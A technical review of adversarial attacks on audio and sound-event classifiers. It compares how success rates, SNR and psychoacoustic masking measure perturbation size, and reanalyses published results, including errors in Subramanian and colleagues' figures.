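$S_{w,j}$ and $S'_{w,j}$ are the magnitudes of the original and altered sounds in cell $j$ of a spectrogram with window length $w$. The sum covers six window lengths from 64 to 2,048 samples, because short windows show when a change happens and long ones show its pitch.

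The logarithm in a log-mel front end gives more weight to changes in quiet parts of the signal. Raising a magnitude from 0.001 to 0.002 increases its natural logarithm by 0.69, but the same increase from 1 to 1.001 adds only 0.001. The size of a perturbation on a log-mel spectrogram therefore has no fixed equivalent in waveform SNR.

### Three probabilities

Subramanian and colleagues report each model's average probability for the true label before and after the attack, and for the new label after it.

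The true label's probability before the attack shows how strongly the classifier favoured that label. It doesn't measure the distance to the decision boundary, which also depends on the gradient.

The new label's probability shows how confident the classifier is in its error. The true label's probability after the attack shows whether the attack suppressed that label or only raised another above it. After DeepFool, the true label still averaged 0.25, against 0.35 for the new one, leaving 0.40 for the other 39 classes. An alarm that sounds whenever the probability of "glass breaking" exceeds 0.2 would still sound for a typical glass-breaking recording altered by DeepFool, even though the attack counts as a success.

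A model that gives high probabilities to clean recordings may also give high probabilities to wrong labels, so when comparing models, the new label's probability is more informative alongside the probability on the clean recording. If a classifier mislabelled the clean recording, "true label" can mean either the annotators' label or the classifier's original output.

Prinz and Flexer cite a music genre experiment by Kereliuk and colleagues in which higher confidence required larger perturbations. The average SNR was 34.5 dB when the target label had to reach a probability of 0.5, and 26.8 dB when it had to reach 0.9. This 7.7 dB difference means the perturbations at 0.9 were about 2.4 times as large in amplitude.

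### Why success and size belong together

The success rate of an untargeted attack on $m$ recordings is

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{D(x_i + r_i) \neq D(x_i)\}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the label changes and 0 otherwise. For a targeted attack, the condition becomes $D(x_i + r_i) = t$. An attacker can usually raise the success rate by allowing larger perturbations. The average SNR can also mislead, because researchers often calculate it only over the successes. An attack limited to very small perturbations succeeds only on the easiest recordings, so only those count toward the average. In Prinz and Flexer's search over attack settings, the highest average SNR was 64.26 dB, but that setting fooled the classifier on only three of 200 recordings.

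Prinz and Flexer therefore compared attacks only at settings that succeeded on enough recordings. Their instrument classifier had an accuracy of 0.835 on the 200 recordings they attacked. They tried many settings for each attack, allowed up to 500 steps, and reported the setting with the highest average SNR among those with at least 150 successes. They then repeated the selection with a minimum of 180. FGSM never reached 180, so they used its highest count, 179. FGSM and PGD were untargeted, while the two versions of their simplified Carlini-Wagner attack had to make the classifier predict a randomly chosen label. The multi-scale version replaces the squared L2 norm with the spectrogram distance above.

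| Minimum successes | Attack | Successes out of 200 | Accuracy after attack | Average SNR (dB) | Median steps | New label's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | FGSM | 153 | 0.250 | −7.74 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 150 | PGD | 151.8 | 0.171 | 40.13 | 15.8 | 0.55 |
| 150 | C&W | 153.2 | 0.201 | 44.23 | 51.4 | 0.45 |
| 150 | Multi-scale C&W | 163.6 | 0.167 | 43.82 | 71.6 | 0.44 |
| 180 | FGSM | 179 | 0.130 | −24.83 | 1 | 0.86 |
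| 180 | PGD | 190.8 | 0.026 | 16.47 | 2.0 | 0.74 |
| 180 | C&W | 180.2 | 0.094 | 42.98 | 66.1 | 0.44 |
| 180 | Multi-scale C&W | 196.4 | 0.024 | 39.49 | 22.6 | 0.49 |

Fractions appear because Prinz and Flexer averaged five runs of every attack except FGSM. A negative SNR means that the perturbation is stronger than the recording. At −24.83 dB, the perturbation has 17 times the recording's amplitude, so FGSM's 179 successes are little evidence of how well small perturbations work. White noise, used as a control at about 42 dB, lowered the network's accuracy only from 0.835 to 0.79.

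The gap between PGD and C&W depends on the minimum number of successes required. With a minimum of 150, PGD's perturbations are 1.6 times larger in amplitude than C&W's, and with a minimum of 180 they are 21 times larger. The gap at 180 may be partly due to the settings Prinz and Flexer tried, since the selected PGD setting exceeded the minimum by almost 11 successes and needed a median of only two steps. A setting between the two they reported might have reached 180 successes at a much higher SNR.

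Averages also hide differences between recordings. When Prinz and Flexer used C&W to turn every sound into "accordion", the SNR averaged 37.4 dB with a standard deviation of 10.7 dB, or a factor of 3.4 in amplitude.

### Three ways to compare models

Studies of model architecture use three measures of how easily an attack fools a model: the success rate at a fixed perturbation size, the smallest perturbation that reaches a fixed success rate, and the number of gradient computations the attack needs. These measures can rank the same two models differently.

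Suppose half the recordings fool model A at an SNR of 60 dB and the other half only at 20 dB, which is a larger perturbation. Every recording fools model B at 40 dB. If the attacker must keep the SNR at 50 dB or higher, the success rate is 50% on A and zero on B. If the limit is 30 dB, it is still 50% on A but 100% on B. The SNR of the smallest successful perturbation averages 40 dB for both models. A success rate at one fixed size can therefore make either model look weaker, and reporting the rate at several sizes avoids this. A fixed size is also uninformative if it is so large that every model fails on every recording.

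*Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* treats the SNR as the most interesting result for an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation. The SNR works well when nearly every attack succeeds. When some fail, researchers need to say whether they excluded the failures, because excluding them makes a resistant model look weaker.

The number of gradient computations measures the attacker's effort. It depends on the attack's settings as well as the model, as PGD's drop from 15.8 steps to 2 shows. One step can also require several gradients (DeepFool needs one per class), and a gradient takes longer to compute in some networks than in others. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) attacked each of four networks for about an hour on the same type of processor, which allowed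 20,000 steps on two networks, 10,000 on another and 5,000 on the slowest. They argued that slow gradients give a model real protection. Using equal numbers of steps instead of equal time produced the same ranking in their experiment, but it may not in others.

### Does SNR predict what people hear?

SNR gives one number for the whole recording, but listeners hear each moment and pitch separately. For example, a drum hit that fades to near-silence might have an RMS amplitude of 0.1 over the whole clip. A perturbation spread evenly across the clip at an SNR of 50 dB has an amplitude of about 0.0003. If the end of the clip has an amplitude of 0.0001, the perturbation is 10 dB louder than the sound there. Segmental SNR reduces this problem by averaging the SNRs of short segments. *Dompteur* (2021) uses it to approximate perceived quality, with a listening test as a check.

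Vadillo and Santana (2020) tested how loudness affects detection in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*. They attacked a speech command classifier with universal perturbations, each meant to work on every recording of one command. The perturbations' relative peak loudness averaged below −40 dB for every class except silence, well under the −32 dB that earlier speech studies had accepted. Eighteen people then took an ABX test, in which a listener hears a clean clip and its altered version and says which one a third clip matches. Listeners were right 97.2% of the time for quiet clips, 91.7% for medium ones and 55.6% for loud ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Each group had only 36 trials, but the difference between quiet and loud clips is too large to be chance.

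Vadillo and Santana propose comparing average amplitudes as well as peaks, and measuring both separately for the spoken word and the background around it. One clip on their page of sound samples, *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, measures −35 dB by peaks but −8 dB by the proposed method. The same two researchers repeated the study with 36 listeners (Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida, 2022) and again found the usual measures unreliable. Their results apply less directly to attacks computed for one recording at a time, which need smaller perturbations. They had tried such an attack with DeepFool and judged the changes imperceptible, but did not formally test this.

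A larger study found only a weak link between SNR and perceived similarity. Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, had 200 volunteers judge 18,000 pairs of music clips. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.18 when listeners rated similarity and 0.26 when they chose the closer of two versions (1 is perfect agreement). But the clips included changes of pitch, speed and dynamic range, and none came from a gradient-based attack. A slight change of speed shifts the whole waveform and gives a very low SNR even if the music sounds almost the same. SNR may match perceived similarity better when the only change is added noise.

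Attacks based on auditory masking use a measure closer to hearing. A loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies, so an attacker can place more of the perturbation there. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, calculate how much in four steps:

1. Compute the power at each frequency in windows of 2,048 samples, and set the loudest component to 96 dB.
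2. Pick out the maskers, which are peaks that are loud enough to hear in silence and stronger than anything close by in pitch.
3. Estimate how far each masker raises the hearing threshold at the frequencies around it.
4. Combine these thresholds with the threshold in silence to get a limit $\theta(k)$ for each frequency $k$.

The attack then penalises whatever part of the perturbation's level $\bar{p}_r(k)$ exceeds the limit:

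$$\ell_\theta = \frac{1}{N/2 + 1} \sum_{k=0}^{N/2} \max\big(\bar{p}_r(k) - \theta(k),\, 0\big)$$

Here $N$ is the window length. Qin and colleagues first find a perturbation under an L-infinity bound, then remove the bound and reduce the masking penalty while keeping the target transcription.

One study recruited 80 people online to compare masked adversarial examples with the earlier Carlini-Wagner speech attack. Listeners who heard one clip at a time reported noise in 19% of clean clips, 66% of Carlini-Wagner examples and 23% of masked examples. The difference was easier to hear side by side, and listeners picked the clean clip over the masked one 66% of the time. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* reports that masking does not improve the SNR over the Carlini-Wagner attack, so SNR would not reflect most of this gain.

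Online tests like this one are weak evidence that a perturbation is inaudible. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) notes that researchers cannot control the participants' equipment or hearing. Schwarzer and colleagues instead recruited 15 audio and multimedia researchers, who mostly work with good headphones, and lowered the masking limits by 16 dB as a safety margin. These listeners got 59% of ABX trials right, which was not significantly above chance, though accuracy was much higher for some people and some clips. The team also compared the masked attack with simple norm-bounded attacks, adjusting the bounds until both harmed a network's performance roughly equally. The norm-bounded perturbations had more audible energy.

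Masking limits are not a common standard either. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) raises them by up to 40 dB in some tests, which allows perturbations with up to 100 times the amplitude of the estimated threshold.

Some recent attacks allow audible noise. *TransferBreaker* (2026) fixes the SNR at 27 dB and describes the result as a steady hiss, faintly audible in pauses between words. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) aims only to keep recordings usable, and its listeners gave the altered audio an average quality score of 3.01. In *SirenAttack*'s (2019) listening study, people recognised altered speech commands almost as often as clean ones (92% and 93.5%), but 38.5% of participants found the altered audio a little noisy and another 10.5% found it noisy.

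For music, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, compared PGD with a masking-based attack on one convolutional and two attention-based classifiers. Both attacks tried to change an explanation of the classifier's output without changing its label. On PESQ, an automatic quality score that runs up to 4.5, PGD's median was about 2.8 on every model, while the masking-based attack scored between 3.8 and 4.4. They report no SNRs or listening tests, so some of the masking-based attack's higher scores may come from smaller perturbations rather than better-hidden ones. Dense rock and electronic tracks were the easiest to attack within the masking limits, and sparse recordings with frequent silences were the hardest. This matters for sound event datasets because many of their clips contain one short sound followed by near-silence.

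## What happened when five classifiers of the same sounds were attacked?

Subramanian and colleagues ran the same attacks on five networks that two teams had built to recognise the same 41 classes of sound. Iqbal and colleagues built VGG13, CRNN and GCNN, and Jeong and Lim built dense-mel and dense-wav. According to the results on DCASE's *General-purpose audio tagging of Freesound content with AudioSet labels*, Jeong and Lim had the highest score in the competition and Iqbal and colleagues the third highest. Their competition entries combined several networks, but Subramanian and colleagues attacked single ones.

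| Model | Input | Distinctive part | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | Log-mel spectrogram | Plain convolutions | 97.1% | 80.9% |
| CRNN | Log-mel spectrogram | A recurrent layer after the convolutions | 97.7% | 84.4% |
| GCNN | Log-mel spectrogram | A gate on every convolution | 98.0% | 84.4% |
| dense-mel | Log-mel spectrogram | Densely connected layers | 98.8% | 89.9% |
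| dense-wav | Raw waveform | Densely connected layers | 97.0% | 86.1% |

On the 1,600 test clips, VGG13 makes about 305 mistakes and dense-mel about 162.

Iqbal and colleagues made CRNN and GCNN by changing one part of VGG13 for each, so a comparison of either with VGG13 is easier to interpret than one between Jeong and Lim's dense-mel and dense-wav. Dense-mel has eight modules and about 11 million trainable parameters, while dense-wav has 15 modules and about 16 million. A difference between the two models' results could therefore come from depth or size as well as from the input.

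For the untargeted attacks, Subramanian and colleagues picked six recordings at random from each class, 246 in total, because attacking the whole dataset would have taken too long. Every class therefore counts equally, although the competition's test set has between 25 and 110 clips per class. With five models, there are 1,230 cases for each attack, and one failure lowers a model's success rate by 0.4 percentage points.

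The study calls each recording's label before the attack the "ground truth", which normally means the annotators' label. In a follow-up later in 2019, Subramanian and colleagues converted the clean recordings to high-quality MP3, and the models gave the ground-truth label all 1,230 times. Networks with these accuracies would not do that on randomly chosen clips. Most likely, either the team drew only from recordings that all five models classified correctly, or "ground truth" means each model's own original output. Either way, the models' mistakes on clean recordings do not inflate the success rates.

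### Four untargeted attacks

White noise and FGSM were the baselines, both at an SNR of 20 dB, while DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner had no fixed perturbation size. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, and the last column is the unweighted average of the SNRs that Subramanian and colleagues report for each of the five models.

| Attack | Labels changed (of 1,230) | New label's probability | Original label's probability after attack | SNR in the study's summary | Average of the five models' SNRs |
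|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 260 (21.1%) | 0.37 | 0.16 | 20.00 dB | not reported by model |
| FGSM | 383 (31.1%) | 0.31 | 0.10 | 19.99 dB | not reported by model |
| DeepFool | 1,229 (99.9%) | 0.35 | 0.25 | 41.81 dB | 50.0 dB |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1,224 (99.5%) | 0.71 | 0.02 | 46.23 dB | 51.1 dB |

FGSM changed only 123 more labels than white noise did. This is surprisingly few, because on a linear classifier a perturbation that follows the gradient is hundreds of times more effective than noise of the same size. DeepFool changed nearly every label with perturbations about 30 dB smaller, or 1/32 of the amplitude, so the models were not hard to fool. FGSM probably did badly because its single step was too long for the gradient to remain accurate. Subramanian and colleagues tried only one step size, but a shorter step might have changed more labels.

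The white noise result is uncertain. In the follow-up, adding white noise at 20 dB to the clean recordings changed 13.3% of the labels, or 164 cases, compared with 260 in the first paper. The two counts should differ a little because noise is random, but a gap of 96 is too large to be chance, and neither paper explains it. FGSM's lead over white noise is 10 percentage points using the count of 260 and 18 using the count of 164.

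The summary SNRs for the two stronger attacks are also wrong. DeepFool's 41.81 dB is the value for dense-wav, the lowest of the five, and an average cannot equal the lowest value unless all the values are the same. Someone probably copied the last row of the table in place of the average. The Carlini-Wagner figure of 46.23 dB matches no single model, and its origin is unclear. Averaging the models' noise powers instead of their decibels does not explain either number, since it gives 47.3 dB for DeepFool and 49.8 dB for Carlini-Wagner. The follow-up reports 50 dB and 51.26 dB for the same adversarial examples, close to the plain averages.

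The error affects the comparison between the attacks. According to the summary, DeepFool's perturbations are 4.4 dB larger than Carlini-Wagner's, or 1.7 times the amplitude. But the plain averages differ by only 1.1 dB, or 1.13 times the amplitude, and most of that difference comes from dense-wav.

Two smaller errors in the original paper could confuse readers. It lists DeepFool's success rate as 99.99%, but one failure in 1,230 gives 99.92%. The introduction also describes the adversarial examples as having a "very low signal-to-noise ratio", when their ratio is high because the perturbation is small.

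### How large a perturbation each model needed

Almost every DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded, so the models differ in the size of the perturbations rather than in success rate. Each ratio in this table is the recording's amplitude divided by the perturbation's.

| Model | DeepFool successes (of 246) | DeepFool SNR | Ratio | Carlini-Wagner successes (of 246) | Carlini-Wagner SNR | Ratio |
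|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dense-mel | 245 | 55.42 dB | 590 | 245 | 55.67 dB | 607 |
| VGG13 | 246 | 52.47 dB | 420 | 246 | 52.10 dB | 403 |
| GCNN | 246 | 50.97 dB | 354 | 246 | 51.32 dB | 368 |
| CRNN | 246 | 49.40 dB | 295 | 246 | 50.64 dB | 340 |
| dense-wav | 246 | 41.81 dB | 123 | 241 | 45.62 dB | 191 |

The models ranked in the same order by perturbation size under both attacks. Dense-mel needed the smallest perturbations and dense-wav the largest. The comparisons below use geometric means of amplitude, because averaging decibels is the same as averaging its logarithm.

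Perturbation size differed by far the most between the two DenseNets. Perturbations on dense-wav were 13.6 dB larger than on dense-mel under DeepFool (4.8 times the relative amplitude) and 10 dB larger under Carlini-Wagner (3.2 times). The recurrent layer made much less difference. Perturbations on CRNN were 3.1 dB larger than on VGG13 under DeepFool (1.4 times the amplitude) and 1.5 dB larger under Carlini-Wagner (1.2 times). The model with gates in place of a recurrent layer differed from VGG13 by 1.5 dB under DeepFool (a factor of 1.2) and 0.8 dB under Carlini-Wagner (a factor of 1.1). Perturbation amplitudes on all four spectrogram models were within about a factor of two of each other.

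Subramanian and colleagues concluded from the DenseNet gap that models fed raw audio might be more robust, but they compared only one pair of models, which also differ in depth and size.

The 10 dB figure is the better estimate of that gap. A successful attack shows that a perturbation of that size works, but a smaller one may work too. On dense-wav, DeepFool's perturbations were 3.8 dB larger than Carlini-Wagner's, so DeepFool must have missed smaller perturbations on many of the recordings. The five recordings on which Carlini-Wagner failed cannot explain this difference, because leaving out five of 246 values would change an average far less. An even better attack might find smaller perturbations on any of the five models and change the gaps again.

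The study gives no standard deviations, so the smaller gaps are hard to judge, but later work allows a rough estimate. When Subramanian and colleagues attacked VGG13 again in 2020, SNRs varied between recordings with a standard deviation of about 6 dB. With 246 recordings, the standard error of a difference between two averages would then be about 0.5 dB. If SNRs varied as much as in one of Prinz and Flexer's tests (10.7 dB), the standard error would be about 1 dB. Both estimates treat the averages as independent, so they are probably too large if the models were attacked on the same recordings. The DenseNet gap and the 3.1 dB gap between VGG13 and CRNN are much larger than these errors, but the 0.8 dB gap between VGG13 and GCNN under Carlini-Wagner could easily be due to chance. The estimates don't include variation from training, since the study had only one trained copy of each network.

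Test accuracy is a poor guide to how large a perturbation is needed to fool a model. Dense-mel was the most accurate of the five models but needed the smallest perturbations. Among the other four, VGG13 was less accurate than CRNN and GCNN and needed smaller perturbations than they did, while dense-wav was the most accurate and needed the largest. Confidence on clean recordings is no better a guide, because the two DenseNets gave their original labels almost the same average probability (0.95 and 0.94) despite needing the smallest and largest perturbations.

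### Confidence in the wrong label

| Model | Original label, clean | New label, DeepFool | Original label, DeepFool | New label, Carlini-Wagner | Original label, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| CRNN | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| GCNN | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| dense-mel | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| dense-wav | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.02 |

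After the Carlini-Wagner attack, the DenseNets gave the wrong label an average probability of about 0.9, compared with 0.6 for the other three models. For dense-mel, the perturbation had 1/607 of the recording's amplitude. A monitoring system that ignores labels with a probability below 0.8 would accept the wrong label for a typical Carlini-Wagner example on either DenseNet and ignore it on VGG13. It would also ignore many of VGG13's labels for clean recordings, because their average probability is only 0.69.

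Much of the difference in confidence existed before the attack. After Carlini-Wagner, the new label's probability is 97% of the clean label's on dense-mel and 95% on dense-wav, compared with 81% to 86% on the other three classifiers. The DenseNets are therefore somewhat more confident in their errors relative to their clean predictions, but the difference is mainly that they give high probabilities to their predictions on both clean and attacked audio.

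Training may be part of the reason. Both teams used mixup, which blends two recordings into one training example and blends their labels in the same proportions. A blend of 70% cello and 30% siren has a target of 0.7 for cello and 0.3 for siren. Iqbal and colleagues drew the proportions evenly between 0 and 1, so the stronger recording made up 75% of a blend on average. Jeong and Lim used a distribution that favours lopsided blends, with an average of about 84%, so their networks learned from targets closer to 0 and 1. The attacks also used probabilities for the DenseNets and logits for the other models, which might affect the confidence of the result.

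DeepFool affected the two kinds of model differently. On VGG13, the new and original labels had a combined probability of only 0.39, so the other 39 classes shared 0.61. On dense-mel, the other classes shared just 0.14. DeepFool thus made VGG13 generally uncertain rather than confidently wrong, with one wrong class slightly more probable than the rest.

Carlini-Wagner made all five models more confident in the new label than DeepFool did, with perturbations that were smaller or only slightly larger. On VGG13, the new label's probability was 0.59 with Carlini-Wagner and 0.22 with DeepFool, though Carlini-Wagner's perturbations were only 4% larger in amplitude. On the other four models, its perturbations were smaller than DeepFool's. For a given attack and model, more confidence normally requires a larger perturbation, as Kereliuk and colleagues found for music genres, so DeepFool's perturbations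 on those four models must have been larger than necessary.

### Which wrong labels appeared

An untargeted attack succeeds when it produces any wrong label, so the resulting labels might show which sounds a network treats as similar. Subramanian and colleagues counted how often each label appeared. DeepFool's labels were concentrated, with a large peak at label 37, while Carlini-Wagner's were spread more evenly and peaked at label 38.

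The study calls these classes, numbered 37 and 38, "Tearing" and "Telephone", but those names do not match the numbering in its plots of the instrument attacks. There, bass drum is 3, cello 6, clarinet 8, oboe 29, snare drum 33 and violin 39, which are their positions in an alphabetical list of the competition's classes, counting from zero. In that list, tearing is 36, telephone is 37 and trumpet is 38. The peaks were therefore either tearing and telephone, with both numbers one too high, or telephone and trumpet, with both names wrong.

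The team did not see the models confusing any obvious pairs of sounds, and took this as a sign that acoustics does not explain the new labels. A count of new labels is weak evidence for that, because it doesn't show which recordings got each label. Twenty new "telephone" labels could have come from similar sounds or from twenty unrelated classes. The targeted attacks are a more direct test.

### Turning one instrument into another

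Subramanian and colleagues attacked recordings from six instrument classes that form three similar pairs: bass drum and snare drum, cello and violin, and clarinet and oboe. They used six recordings of each instrument, 36 in all, and tried to make each model classify every recording as each of the other five instruments. They ran 180 attacks per model, or 900 across the five models, with each of two methods, L-BFGS and Carlini-Wagner. If networks classify sounds somewhat as people do, it should be easier to make them classify a cello as a violin than as a snare drum.

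The original study plots the targeted success rates without giving an overall number, and describes Carlini-Wagner's as higher than L-BFGS's and both as lower than the untargeted rates. The totals can be calculated from the percentages in the follow-up, which all fit 736 adversarial examples for L-BFGS and 837 for Carlini-Wagner. The success rates would then be 82% and 93%. The same calculation for the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack gives 1,224, exactly the number in the original study, so the method seems sound.

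When targeted attacks succeeded in the follow-up, the classifiers also gave the chosen label a high probability, averaging 0.98 for L-BFGS and 0.97 for Carlini-Wagner.

This table gives the average SNR in decibels for each pair under L-BFGS, with the original instrument on the left and the target along the top.

| Original | Bass drum | Snare drum | Cello | Violin | Clarinet | Oboe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
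| Bass drum | – | 60.9 | 60.8 | 61.7 | 59.7 | 59.9 | 60.6 |
| Snare drum | 52.1 | – | 52.2 | 51.7 | 50.3 | 50.1 | 51.3 |
| Cello | 55.4 | 56.0 | – | 57.0 | 55.8 | 54.3 | 55.7 |
| Violin | 56.0 | 56.7 | 58.6 | – | 57.8 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
| Clarinet | 57.3 | 57.8 | 56.7 | 58.1 | – | 57.6 | 57.5 |
| Oboe | 54.5 | 54.6 | 54.8 | 55.4 | 55.4 | – | 54.9 |

The original sound affects the size of the perturbation much more than the target does. The average SNR for the six original instruments ranges from 51.3 dB for snare drum to 60.6 dB for bass drum, even though the two drums are one of the similar pairs. Relative to the recordings, the perturbations on snare drums were therefore 2.9 times larger than those on bass drums. For a given original instrument, the choice of target changes the SNR by at most 2.7 dB. With only six recordings per instrument, a few unusual clips could account for part of the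 difference between instruments.

Subramanian and colleagues concluded that similar instruments are no easier to turn into each other than dissimilar ones. With L-BFGS, the similar instrument did take a smaller perturbation than the average of the other four targets in all six cases, but the average difference was only 0.9 dB, or about 10% in amplitude. The effect disappeared with Carlini-Wagner, where the similar instrument took a larger perturbation than the average of the others in four of the six cases. Cello was slightly easier to turn into snare drum than into violin, although people can easily hear that it is closer to a violin. Acoustic similarity therefore helps an attacker on these networks very little, if at all.

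### A perturbation too small for the file

The Carlini-Wagner SNRs printed for the targeted experiment cannot be right. They range from 93.0 to 109.1 dB and average 102.7 dB, which would make the perturbations over 200 times smaller than those from L-BFGS and about 380 times smaller than those from the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack. The smallest successful targeted perturbation can never be smaller than the smallest untargeted one, because any perturbation that turns a cello into a violin also counts as an untargeted success. The two experiments used different sets of recordings, but this could not plausibly produce a factor of 380.

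The file format gives another reason for doubt. Fonseca and colleagues distributed the recordings as 16-bit files, where neighbouring sample values are about 0.00003 apart. For a recording with an RMS amplitude of 0.1, a perturbation at 105 dB has an amplitude of

$$\text{RMS}(r) = 0.1 \times 10^{-105/20} \approx 0.00000056$$

The perturbation's RMS amplitude is 1/54 of the distance between neighbouring values in a 16-bit file. Saving the altered sound in that format rounds each sample to the nearest value, so a sample changes only if the perturbation moves it by at least half that distance, or 27 times the RMS amplitude. If the perturbation is spread fairly evenly, no sample moves that far, and the saved file is identical to the original.

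The calculation shows that such a perturbation would be lost or hidden by rounding error in an ordinary sound file, but it does not by itself prove that the attack never found one. The five networks take audio resampled to 32,000 samples per second, and resampling produces samples that fall between the 16-bit values. A trace of the perturbation could then survive in the saved file, under rounding error with about 16 times its amplitude. Software can also keep audio in a more precise format while an attack runs.

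In the follow-up, which uses the adversarial examples from the first study, the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack has an average SNR of 50.49 dB, about half the earlier 102.7 dB. The L-BFGS average barely changed, from 56.2 dB to 56.25 dB. Subramanian and colleagues probably put a ratio of powers into the formula for amplitudes when they calculated the first Carlini-Wagner figure, which would exactly double the decibels. This is an inference, since they do not mention a correction. Half of 102.7 dB is 51.35 dB, not 50.49 dB, so something else may have changed as well.

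The corrected figure reverses the ranking of the two targeted attacks. Subramanian and colleagues wrote in the first study that Carlini-Wagner needs less perturbation than L-BFGS, but its average SNR is 50.49 dB against 56.25 dB for L-BFGS, which makes its perturbations almost twice as large. L-BFGS failed more often, though, and if it failed on the hardest recordings, its average SNR looks better than it should.

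Even the corrected SNRs depend on how the team ran the attack. To generate adversarial examples quickly in their 2020 experiments, Subramanian and colleagues stopped the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack once the chosen label's probability passed 0.95, the SNR fell below 20 dB or the attack had run for 5,000 steps. The attack succeeded on 1,479 of the 1,600 test recordings (92%) with VGG13, but the average SNR was only about 29 dB. The perturbations were roughly 12 times larger relative to the recordings than in the 2019 targeted experiment.

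## Are recurrent and attention layers easier to attack than convolutions?

The recurrent layer in the five-model study made little difference. Subramanian and colleagues fooled CRNN on every recording, with perturbations only slightly larger than those needed for VGG13. But that layer reads just four steps. When a recurrent layer reads hundreds of steps, the gradient that an attack relies on can become too small to use. An attention layer avoids this problem because it connects distant moments directly. This gives some reason to expect recurrent models that read many steps to resist gradient attacks best, but published experiments do not support this or any other fixed ranking. Two studies led by the same researcher rank the architectures in opposite orders.

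### Why gradients shrink or grow

The simplest recurrent layer updates a list of numbers $s_t$, called its state, with each new input $x_t$:

$$s_t = \tanh(U x_t + W s_{t-1})$$

$U$ and $W$ are learned matrices. Suppose the classifier bases its label only on the last state, $s_n$. A change to an early input $x_i$ can then reach the output only through all the states in between, and the chain rule adds one factor for each step:

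$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial s_n}\,(D_n W)(D_{n-1} W)\cdots(D_{i+1} W)\,D_i U$$

The diagonal matrix $D_j$ contains the slopes of tanh at step $j$, which lie between 0 and 1. Each product $D_j W$ is the Jacobian of one step, the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the previous one.

With a single unit, the Jacobians are ordinary numbers. If $W$ is 0.9 and the slope is 0.8, each step multiplies the gradient by 0.72, which leaves 3.7% of it after 10 steps and less than a ten-millionth after 50. If $W$ is 1.5 and the slope stays at 0.8, the factor is 1.2, and the gradient grows about 9,000-fold over 50 steps. Such growth is hard to sustain because a large $W$ pushes tanh towards its flat ends. Without any input, a unit with $W = 1.5$ settles at a state of 0.86, where the slope is only 0.26, so the factor is about 0.4 and the gradient shrinks.

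For larger layers, the bound depends on the largest singular value of each matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. *On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies* (2017) shows that one step can stretch the gradient by at most the largest singular value of $D_j$ times that of $W$. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so if the largest singular value of $W$ is below 1, the gradient must vanish over a long enough recording. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) similarly shows that in a linear layer, the gradient vanishes if the largest eigenvalue of $W$ is below 1 and can explode only if that eigenvalue is above 1.

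A long short-term memory (LSTM) layer reduces the problem by carrying part of its state forward through multiplication by a learned "forget gate" between 0 and 1, without passing it through $W$ and tanh at every step. About a third of the gradient along this route remains after 56 steps if the gate averages 0.98, but only 0.3% remains if it averages 0.9.

### A convolutional stand-in for a recurrent target

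*Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications* (Gong and Poellabauer, 2018) reports vanishing gradients in attacks on models that classify how a person speaks. The target model, WaveRNN, splits six seconds of raw speech (96,000 samples) into 150 frames of 40 milliseconds, processes each frame with convolutions and feeds the results to an LSTM layer. In the plotted example, the gradient was close to zero for the first 60,000 samples, so only about the last 56 frames had a usable gradient.

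When the gradient vanishes for the early samples, FGSM still changes them as much as the late ones. These early changes add noise but, to a first approximation, do not affect the loss. An attacker could instead perturb only the end of the recording, so a vanishing gradient alone does not protect a model.

Gong and Poellabauer tried to prove that the gradient must vanish in any recurrent network, but their proof has a gap. It bounds each Jacobian by 1 because the slope of tanh is at most 1, but this leaves out the recurrent weight matrix $W$. The proof also assumes that the classifier produces one output from the last state. If a classifier instead averages its states over the whole recording, each frame has a short route to the output through the state at its own time step, however long the recording is.

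To get around the problem, they built WaveCNN, which has the same front end but six convolutional layers in place of the LSTM. They computed perturbations on WaveCNN with two steps of FGSM and tested them on both networks. The speech came from IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations between ten speakers.

| Task | ε | WaveCNN error, clean → attacked | WaveRNN error, clean → attacked | Error from guessing |
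|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | 0.02 | 12% → 25% | 12% → 31% | 50% |
| Sad or angry | 0.015 | 15% → 42.5% | 16% → 48% | 50% |
| Which of four speakers | 0.032 | 29% → 44% | 31% → 62% | 75% |

At these perturbation sizes, the recurrent network, WaveRNN, made more errors than WaveCNN, even though the perturbations were computed from WaveCNN's gradients. As ε grew, WaveCNN's error rose steadily, while WaveRNN's stayed flat at first and then jumped.

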